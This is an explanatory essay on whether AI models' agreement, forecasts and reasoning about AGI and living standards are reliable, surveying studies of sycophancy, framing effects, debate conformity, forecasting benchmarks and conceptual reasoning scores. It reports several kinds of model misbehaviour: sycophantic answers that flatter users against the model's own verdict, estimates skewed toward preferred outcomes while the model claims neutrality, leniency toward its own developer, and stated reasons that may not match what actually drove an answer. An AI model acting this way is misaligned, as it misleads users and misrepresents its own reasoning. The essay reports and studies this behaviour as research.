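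AI models train on much of the same text and can share its errors, so they may agree without having reached their answers independently. Opper calls agreement among five frontier models "a stronger signal than any single answer" on its page about the tool, which would be true if the models' answers were independent.

The best measurement of this comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, using the wording of a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters,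 so many models may have been repeating a number from their training data. The question was about extinction, not living standards, but agreement among six models about AGI and workers could easily have the same cause.

Kauk also shows why a single run is weak evidence. Only about 54% of the variation between single answers came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest was chance variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised that share to 85%.

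Votes in the second round of a debate are even less independent. In the three Opper debates that had a second round, four of the five votes that started outside the largest group moved into it, and none of the 13 votes in the largest group moved. Either better arguments or conformity could produce this pattern.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reasons models change their answers in a debate. They gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice exam questions and looked at the ones on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% switched to another copy's answer when the copy saw the others' votes without their reasons. Sharing full reasoning improved individual answers slightly, but the majority vote was right 77.35%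 of the time with or without it. So when a model changes its vote in a debate, the cause may be the other models' arguments, their votes, or just a second chance to answer.

Newer models may be less likely to change their answers on questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but their final choice matched their initial one in more than 92% of comparisons. No model faced more than two opponents, whereas Claude faced five in Opper's debate.

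The reasons models give for switching also deserve some suspicion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that an open model's new answer was often predictable before the model had written any reasoning. This was true of 65% of changes that followed messages from other models, and 22% of those that followed the model's own reflection. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of four models that had adopted a unanimous majority's answer, and could often still find the premise behind the original answer. Both experiments used small models (nine billion parameters in the first) and different kinds of question, but they are a reason not to take Gemini's account of what persuaded it at face value.

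### Wording and the order of options

The best evidence on wording comes from political questions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the US, the UK and Australia. One part of the experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. The closed models differed a lot on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in less than 1%.

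Building opposite assumptions into the question moved the average answer by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, more than the 0.74 points for loaded terms. Some of that shift may be models responding reasonably to the assumption they were given. But the Opper prompt about workers makes the very strong assumption that people can no longer provide economic value, so a different premise could well have produced a different vote.

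The order of the options can also affect the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, although it used a very small model. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), the consistency of political choices across two option orders ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 in tests covering Brazil, Chile and France. The models in each Opper panel referred to the options by the same letters, so they were all given the options in the same order. If that order favoured one answer, it could have pushed all six models the same way.

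### Agreeing with the user

The Opper prompts didn't include the user's own opinion, but people often reveal theirs when they ask about AGI. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects answers, using 450 policy dilemmas on topics including the economy, welfare and technology. The researchers gave 13 models a news item either alone, with a user's opinion, or with a description of the user's political type. Other models scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

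When the user stated a right-leaning opinion instead of a left-leaning one, Llama 3.3's answers moved 10.3 points to the right, while Qwen3-32B's moved only 1.1. The answers of Kimi K2.5, which was also on the Opper panels, moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. But descriptions of the user affected Kimi more than almost any other model, which a test using only stated opinions would have missed. Its answers differed by 15.8 points between users described as left-wing and those described as right-wing.

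Sycophancy also affected which facts the models included. The share of responses that gave one side's facts or arguments but left out the other's rose from 9% without any information about the user to 28% when the user stated an opinion. Someone who tells a model that AGI will ruin workers may get an essay in which every sentence is accurate but which omits the evidence about falling prices.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave more considerations for the user's view than against it. Sycophancy showed no significant trend since 2024, so it probably won't disappear with the next model. Models can also give users a more flattering judgement than the one they reach independently. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent verdicts on personal disputes with what they told the person involved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched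 from blaming the person to clearing them at a rate of 27.7%, GPT-5 at 40.6% and Llama 3.3 at 46.3%.

### Slants towards AI and towards the left

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models open-ended questions about what to study, where to invest, which career to choose and what startup to found. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. Because recommending AI could simply be good advice, the researchers also asked the models to estimate salaries and checked the estimates against US government records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% in AI jobs and by 3.5% in closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the actual difference in pay between matched jobs was 2.7%.

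This bias could push an essay on AGI towards predicting either abundance or poverty. A model that exaggerates the value of AI might exaggerate the growth AI will bring, but also how completely it will replace people. The bias is therefore better evidence that models overstate the size of the change than that they lean towards predicting abundance.

Models also skew their estimates towards outcomes they seem to prefer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that money would go to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They estimate that this swayed about 80% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% of those from GPT-5.6. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring where the money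 would go, while revising their numbers until they landed on the good side.

Some of their other questions are closer to the economics of AGI. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that, when discussing 206 negative news stories, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient toward their own makers, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no sign of this. Such bias could affect answers about whether governments should tax AI companies or take a share of them. In the Opper panels, however, most of the models predicted something much worse for workers than what they chose for the world, so wishful thinking didn't dominate their predictions.

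The unanimous vote for social ownership fits a left-leaning pattern that several researchers have found. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that open models tend to support a larger welfare state and oppose liberal economic policy. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the effects of economic policies, in which models gave particular weight to employment.

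A slant in factual judgement would be an error, unlike a preference for redistribution. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on published economic findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Closed models were right 72.5% of the time when the finding favoured the interventionist side and 64.1% when it favoured the market side. For open models the gap was 14.2 points. Across all the models, the gap was especially large for findings on welfare and redistribution.

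Ideology may not explain the whole gap. About 58% of the findings favoured intervention, and the models predicted such results at almost the same rate, so a model that guessed from what economists usually publish would also show a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points more accurate on findings that favoured markets, yet it still chose socially owned AGI.

Models' political leanings can also seem different when the choice is concrete. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, then had nine leading ones vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Those nine leaned left on the questionnaire but voted closer to the centre on the referenda. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. "Socially owned AGI pays universal dividends" is more like a questionnaire item, so a bill that named the companies,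 the price and the taxpayers who would cover it might not have won six votes out of six.

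## How well do AI systems forecast events that can be checked?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers have tested this skill almost entirely on near-term events in a familiar economy. If it extended to predicting the effects of AGI, a model's prediction about living standards would deserve serious consideration, even if the model had a political slant.

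### How a forecast gets its score

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. To test a model on a question like this, researchers record the probability it gives, wait for the outcome and calculate a Brier score.

One score is weak evidence, because events that a good forecaster gives an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. Over ten such forecasts, the eight that come true score 0.04 each and the two that don't score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Researchers therefore need a lot of questions, and writing them by hand is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, on topics such as court cases, markets and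 the Gaza war. Other agents looked up the answers in January 2026. A human expert checked 100 of these answers and found four errors.

### Inside the AIA Forecaster

An AI forecasting system usually consists of a language model and a program that takes it through several stages of research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the hedge fund Bridgewater. The system gives the same question to several copies of a model, called agents. Each agent searches the news independently, uses what it finds to decide what to search for next, and then writes down its reasoning and a probability.

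The agents often disagree, even though they are copies of one another. One may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Suppose five agents estimate the chance that unemployment will pass some level by March at 20%, 25%, 25%, 30% and 70%. The average is 34%, but the 70% estimate may come from an agent that misread a date.

Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of the forecasts was hard to beat. A model that read all the forecasts and chose a final number did substantially worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent worked better. It looks for the points on which the other agents disagree and runs extra searches to settle them. In the example, it might find the misread date and settle on 25%.

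The last stage is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that models give forecasts too close to 50%, for example answering 60% when the true chance is about 85%. That error worsens the expected Brier score from about 0.13 to 0.19. Platt scaling corrects it by moving probabilities away from 50%. If the correction squares the odds, a forecast of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) becomes 10% (1 to 9), while 50% stays the same.

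This correction improves the score without adding any reasons. The system's accuracy comes from the searches, the combination of several runs and the correction, so an essay that a chatbot writes in one attempt won't necessarily be as accurate. Researchers also need past questions with known answers to choose the size of the correction, and they have none about life after AGI. If models are overconfident on that subject instead of too cautious, the correction would make their forecasts worse.

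### The standing in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model's Brier score was 0.020 worse than the superforecasters', according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, equivalent to about a year of progress, and projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026.

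In July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best of them, from the startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least this much 41% of the time by chance. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, so the case for their parity is weaker.

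ForecastBench also reports an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford reports that by October superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and models without special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who always gave the correct outcome a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9. Harford remarks that ordinary people and untuned models are much closer to guessing than to perfection, though this depends partly on the scale. On the index, superforecasters are 38% of the way from guessing to perfection. The same accuracy gives a Brier score of about 0.097, which is 61% of the way.

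Most people who ask about AGI use an ordinary chatbot, so the figure for untuned models may be the most relevant, but it is also the least settled. The institute had already reported in October 2025 that models outperformed the public, and Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate contest between its ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team made up of the ten best bots. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the Pros said 73%, the bots score about −20; if the Pros said 60.2%, the bots score about −0.3. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages:

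| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935). The average is near zero, but the teams' answers may still have differed, because large wins and losses can cancel out. The best individual people are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took nine of the top ten places in the spring.

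People and bots compete on about fifty questions in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots, but had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. Luck has a large effect on the ranking because there are so few questions.

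AI may not pull far ahead of human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how predictable such events are, and that the best people are already close to the limit. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but hasn't found a decisive argument against this prediction, and he expects the question to be settled in the next year or two. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, and the same limit applies to economies, better models won't do much to settle whether AGI will bring mass poverty or mass abundance.

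### How the tests can mislead

Forecasting tests most easily go wrong when the answer leaks to the model. A model trained in 2025 may have seen the result of the 2024 US election in its training data. An older model can still find the result if its search tool returns a page updated after the election. Alur and colleagues built a system to detect such leaks and tested their forecaster on markets that were still open. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests use only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so leaks are a bigger problem for older, retrospective studies than for the late-2026 results.

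Easy questions can also make a forecaster look good. About 29% of the questions in the test by Bosse and colleagues resolved "yes". Someone who knew only that and answered 29% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.134 is clearly better than both, but 0.21 is the fairer baseline.

Some questions also suit machines better than people. About half the dispute over ForecastBench concerns its "dataset questions", which a program generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Models can quickly look up past values and calculate how often a series rises. The other questions, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that one widely cited leaderboard used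 only dataset questions. On market questions, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. Good Judgment is a company built around superforecasters, so it has a stake in the result, but the distinction between the two kinds of question is fair. By July, Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters on market questions too.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, and they can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many did better than copying. Of the 527 forecasters tested as of 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% threshold even if all of them were exactly as good as it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system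 and the superforecasters' median, so the human benchmark did not clearly beat the price either.

Alur and colleagues compared the AIA Forecaster with market prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It was slightly less accurate than the prices, but an average of the two beat the prices alone, so its forecasts contained information that the prices did not. Some people also seem to make money this way. Alexander met a startup founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. However, the founder could choose which bets to make, whereas a benchmark scores a forecaster on every question. Traders who lose money also have less reason to report their results.

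The human baseline is also out of date. The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, on different questions from those today's systems answer. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it has planned a new round with superforecasters. The outdated baseline is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. In the Metaculus contest, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the result is also a near tie, so the claim of parity on short-term questions doesn't depend on the old baseline.

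### Economic questions and longer horizons

These tests cover much shorter periods than an essay on AGI and living standards, which may concern the 2040s. Bosse and colleagues collected their evidence in late October 2025 for questions that resolved by 31 December, and a system can enter ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts.

Economists regularly make longer-term forecasts, and models do less well against them. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compares models with human experts on inflation, growth and unemployment over several horizons, counting how often each side was closer. The models had no consistent advantage, and the experts were closer on long-term inflation almost every time. These counts ignore the size of the errors, so the experts may have been only slightly closer. One exception was headline inflation from late 2012 to early 2015, which the models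 forecast better. But those inflation figures could have been in the training data of any model from 2025, so the models may have reproduced them instead of forecasting.

Machines forecast more accurately at short range. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that the bank's machine-learning model had an average error of 0.22 percentage points on quarterly GDP, compared with 0.21 for its economists. This seems to be a statistical model that uses weekly data, not a language model, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether a chatbot understands the economy.

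A more relevant skill is predicting what a change will do. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well models could predict, from economists' study plans, how large the effects of economic interventions would be. It used only results that came out after the models' training data ended, so that the models would not have seen them already. The models did substantially better than simply predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers. The ranges they gave contained the true result about as often as they should, and were wider for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

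This is the best evidence that models can predict economic consequences they haven't read about, but it comes from cases very different from AGI. A model predicting the effects of a job-training scheme, for example, can draw on studies of earlier schemes, and the scheme leaves the rest of the economy much as it was. AGI could change wages, prices, ownership and politics together, and no earlier studies have measured anything similar.

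The instructions given to forecasting systems may also bias them towards mild outcomes. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a benchmark for predicting changes in the labour market, assigns models different expert roles. It tells the economist to "Dampen extremes and smooth trajectories" and the industry researcher to assume a return towards equilibrium after shocks. Metaculus similarly reminds its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible advice for forecasting next quarter's payrolls, since most things change slowly. But a system with such instructions will tend to predict neither mass poverty nor mass abundance, and a reader who doesn't see the instructions may mistake this for a finding about AGI.

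### What happens if AGI arrives

Questions about AGI's effects are conditional, such as what would happen to wages if AGI arrived. Alexander talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested models on conditional questions about a year ago. He reports that the models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and says it seemed as if they didn't entirely understand the concept. Current models are probably better, but the people he spoke to thought they were still worse than top superforecasters and wouldn't guess how they compared with an ordinary smart person. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

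A model that handles conditional questions badly can give a misleading answer that contains no obvious error. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2045, and a 30% chance of mass poverty if AGI arrives. Ignoring other causes of mass poverty, its overall forecast should be 6%. If it gave AGI an 80% chance and kept the 30% figure, the overall forecast would be 24%. Someone who saw only the 6% might conclude that the model forecasts AGI will be good for workers, when the figure is low largely because the model rates AGI as unlikely. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because an overall probability gives a government little idea of whether its decisions would change the outcome.

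Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure AGI's effects. AGI is more likely to arrive by 2035 if companies have invested heavily in data centres and the economy has grown quickly. Low unemployment might then come from the investment boom and show little about how AGI affects jobs. Alexander makes the same point with elections, where a bad economy can help the opposition win and then continue under the new government.

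One proposed solution is to have an AI system forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare its forecasts for those that differ only in the cause of interest. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but doesn't know of any study of how well it works. Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to find out, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with a national economy. Good results in the game would show that models can distinguish causes from coincidences, but not that they can identify which causes matter in an economy with AGI.

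According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one. A single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. If forecasters do tend to underestimate AI progress, forecasts that give AGI little chance of soon raising or lowering living standards are probably too low as well.

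Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of models' and economists' forecasts for unemployment, wages or growth under advanced AI. Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups of people but no AI systems. The comparison would be easy to run because the questions already exist. For example, models could forecast the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 after rapid AI progress, which the median economist put at 55%.

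The results would be harder to interpret. The survey has been public since March 2026, so a model could match the economists by repeating their answers, much as a bot can copy a market price. In Kauk's study, many models may have done this with surveys of extinction risk. If the models and economists disagreed, that wouldn't show who was right. The 2030 figures will help, but they can test only the forecasts for whichever of the survey's AI scenarios occurs.

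### Does good forecasting show good reasoning?

There is fairly strong evidence that forecasting draws on general ability. To predict a court ruling or a ceasefire, a model has to find relevant facts, weigh conflicting evidence and judge how confident to be. In a test by Bosse and colleagues, more capable models forecast better: Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179 (lower is better). Breaking questions into smaller ones improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, which suggests that careful analysis helps. Bosse and colleagues, who work for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". "Ungameable" is an overstatement, because forecasters can do well on the test by copying a market price.

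Harford gives a better reason to care about these scores: experts and language models are both good at making their opinions sound plausible. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions and waiting to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance, however convincing their explanations. Models can now do well on this kind of test, which should count against the suspicion that they are only imitating how experts talk when they write about the economy.

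But even human superforecasters in one field aren't necessarily superforecasters in another, as Alur and colleagues note. And no one, human or AI, has shown that they can forecast a transformed society decades ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Their reputations rest on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored.

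It will be hard to measure how well AI systems forecast decades ahead. Researchers can't score a twenty-year forecast made in 2026 until 2046, when nobody will be using the model that made it. They also can't test the model by asking it to predict 2006 from the viewpoint of 1986, because its training data covers what happened. They could train a new model only on text from before 1986, but its accuracy wouldn't tell them much about models trained on far more text.

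Until forecasts can be checked, they can only be compared with one another. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and it estimated 7% after five minutes of research. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasts can't be checked before 2040, and all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

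Alexander was less willing to accept the systems' answers about AI. They put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's political allies have put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and Alexander decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable. That may be correct, since the systems have no track record on similar questions. But Alexander admits that it's also a convenient thing to believe about an unwelcome forecast, and a reader who dislikes a model's prediction about AGI could dismiss it on the same grounds.

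## Can AI systems reason where no answer can be checked?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about life after AGI, but people can still examine the argument behind it. Philosophers have long had to work this way because few of their big disputes have ever been settled. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. Their dataset of expert-rated critiques, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), tests how closely models can match the experts' ratings.

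By this measure, models have become fairly good at judging short arguments and are still improving. They do worse at producing a full analysis, which is what someone asking about AGI and living standards wants.

### Rating an argument without settling the question

Each item in LMCA pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on the qualities in this table. The last two columns show the ratings for the weak Aunt Dahlia critique, which objects that the argument's first premise already contains an "ought".

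| Quality | What the rater judges | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
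| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 agreed with the experts about everything except whether the critique was right. A reader can see that the critique is clear, concise and aimed at the central part of the argument without working out whether the objection is true.

Opus 4 wrote in its assessment that the premise describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, which was the information it needed, but then wrote that the content of her belief brings in an "ought" anyway and called this a well-known fallacy. The equivalent mistake in assessing an essay on AGI would be to accuse the writer of assuming that workers will lose their jobs when the writer had only reported that some economists expect it.

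Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Models reasoned more thoroughly when the researchers first showed them some rated examples, and this prevented some but not all of these mistakes.

Centrality and strength are defined numerically. In an example adapted from the rubric, an essay gives a 50% chance that wages will rise far faster than prices and, independently, a 50% chance that governments will redistribute generously. Either would be enough for mass abundance, so the essay puts the chance of abundance at 75%. If a critic refuted the wage claim, the chance of abundance would fall to 50%, the chance of redistribution alone. That is a loss of a third of the original estimate, so a critique of the wage claim has a centrality of about a third. If the critic only halves the chance that wages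 will rise that fast, the strength is 0.5, and the two ratings multiply to a sixth. Reducing 75% by a sixth gives 62.5%, the same result as recalculating the chance of abundance with a 25% chance for wages.

Some of the rules suit philosophy better than economics. An appeal to authority earns no strength, so the objection that most philosophers reject dualism gets 0 unless the critic also gives a reason why dualism is wrong. By the same rule, a critic of the poverty essay would get 0 for citing only the median economist's forecast of 6% unemployment under rapid AI progress. That seems too strict for a question about the economy, because economists' forecasts are some evidence of what will happen. Raters also need to check factual claims only where this is easy, and can otherwise use their best guess. A model could therefore do well on LMCA and still miss an invented statistic about the labour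 share.

### How far the experts agree

The method works only if experts who disagree about the conclusion still give similar ratings. To test this, four researchers separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only when they heard a good reason, not simply because others disagreed.

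Almost all the large disagreements eventually shrank to at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one encouraging case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three disagreements stayed large, and two of them were about politics. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 for a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free. The other political position was that the state should move households to mix ethnic groups and spread wealth, and a critique based on people's right to choose where they live scored from 0.13 to 0.70. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but both resemble the value judgements in the AGI question more than a puzzle about Aunt Dahlia does, so experts might find it harder to agree on how good an objection to universal basic income is.

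### Scoring a model's judgement

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues scored models mainly on whether they put critiques of the same position in the right order. For each pair of critiques, a model received no penalty if it ranked them correctly. If it ranked them the wrong way round, the penalty was the difference between the two critiques' expert ratings, and if it tied them, the penalty was half that difference.

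Suppose experts rate three critiques 0.95, 0.35 and 0, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. The model correctly ranks the first critique above the second, so its loss on that pair is 0. It wrongly ranks the third above the first, for a loss of 0.95, and above the second, for a loss of 0.35. The total loss is 1.30, an average of 0.43 over the three pairs.

A model that gave all three critiques the same rating would have lost only 0.32. The model's entire loss came from rating the worthless critique 0.9, and a rating of 0.1 would have reduced the loss to zero. The weighting makes sense for readers of AI-written essays, who can tolerate a model that confuses two middling arguments but not one that mistakes a worthless argument for the best.

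GPT-5, the best model, lost 0.080 on the real dataset, compared with 0.099 for Opus 4 and 0.173 for random ratings. Random guessing gets half of the weighted comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got a little under a quarter wrong. A human expert did better than GPT-5 on a separate measure that covered the whole rubric. On 209 critiques that two of the experts had both rated, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208.

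Letting the 2025 models "think" (reason at length before answering) made little difference. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained models to think mainly on mathematics and code, and that those habits didn't carry over to conceptual questions. The models tested with and without thinking are now more than a year old. Later models were scored only at maximum effort, so we can't tell from their scores whether thinking has since become more useful.

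### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with two other tests into a broader measure, of which LMCA was the largest part.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Judge arguments on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk | 85 |
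| ACCoRD | 20% | Give probabilities and preferences that are logically consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer multiple-choice questions about decisions, mostly involving predictions or copies of the person or AI deciding | About 100 |

LMCA's scoring has changed too. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. It is 100 if the two sets of ratings move exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ratings of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 in the example would score about −29. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

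On 10 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. They loosely estimate that the best models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027.

Part of Opus 5's 73.6 comes from DTBench, which has little to do with AGI and wages. DTBench contains 407 questions about unusual situations, such as an AI having to cooperate with a near copy of itself, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. If Opus 5 did about as well, it scored roughly 54 points on the other two tests, which matter more here, out of a realistic maximum of 71. That would put it about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the maximum on those two tests.

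More capable models have come out since August. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks. But a high general score doesn't guarantee the best conceptual reasoning. In August, Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's models on many outside benchmarks but scored lower on the conceptual index than another model from the same company. Fable 5 refused some questions, so the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.

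### Checking a model against itself

ACCoRD needs no expert to say what the right answer is. Let A be "most people's real consumption in 2050 is well below today's level", and let B be "a handful of companies own most of the world's robots in 2050". A model gives A a 15% chance. In a separate conversation, a copy of the same model gives a 25% chance that A and B are both true. At least one of these answers is wrong, because every future in which both are true is a future in which A is true. The probabilities have to satisfy

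P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

People often break this rule too. Adding a detail can never make a description more probable, but the description with the robots sounds more likely because it includes a cause.

Essays about AGI are especially prone to this problem because they explain an outcome by adding causes. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that wages will collapse, a 70% chance that a small group will own most of the machines if wages do collapse, and a 40% chance that redistribution will fail if both happen. The chance of mass poverty by this route is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 17%. A reader who finds each step believable could easily conclude that mass poverty is more likely than not.

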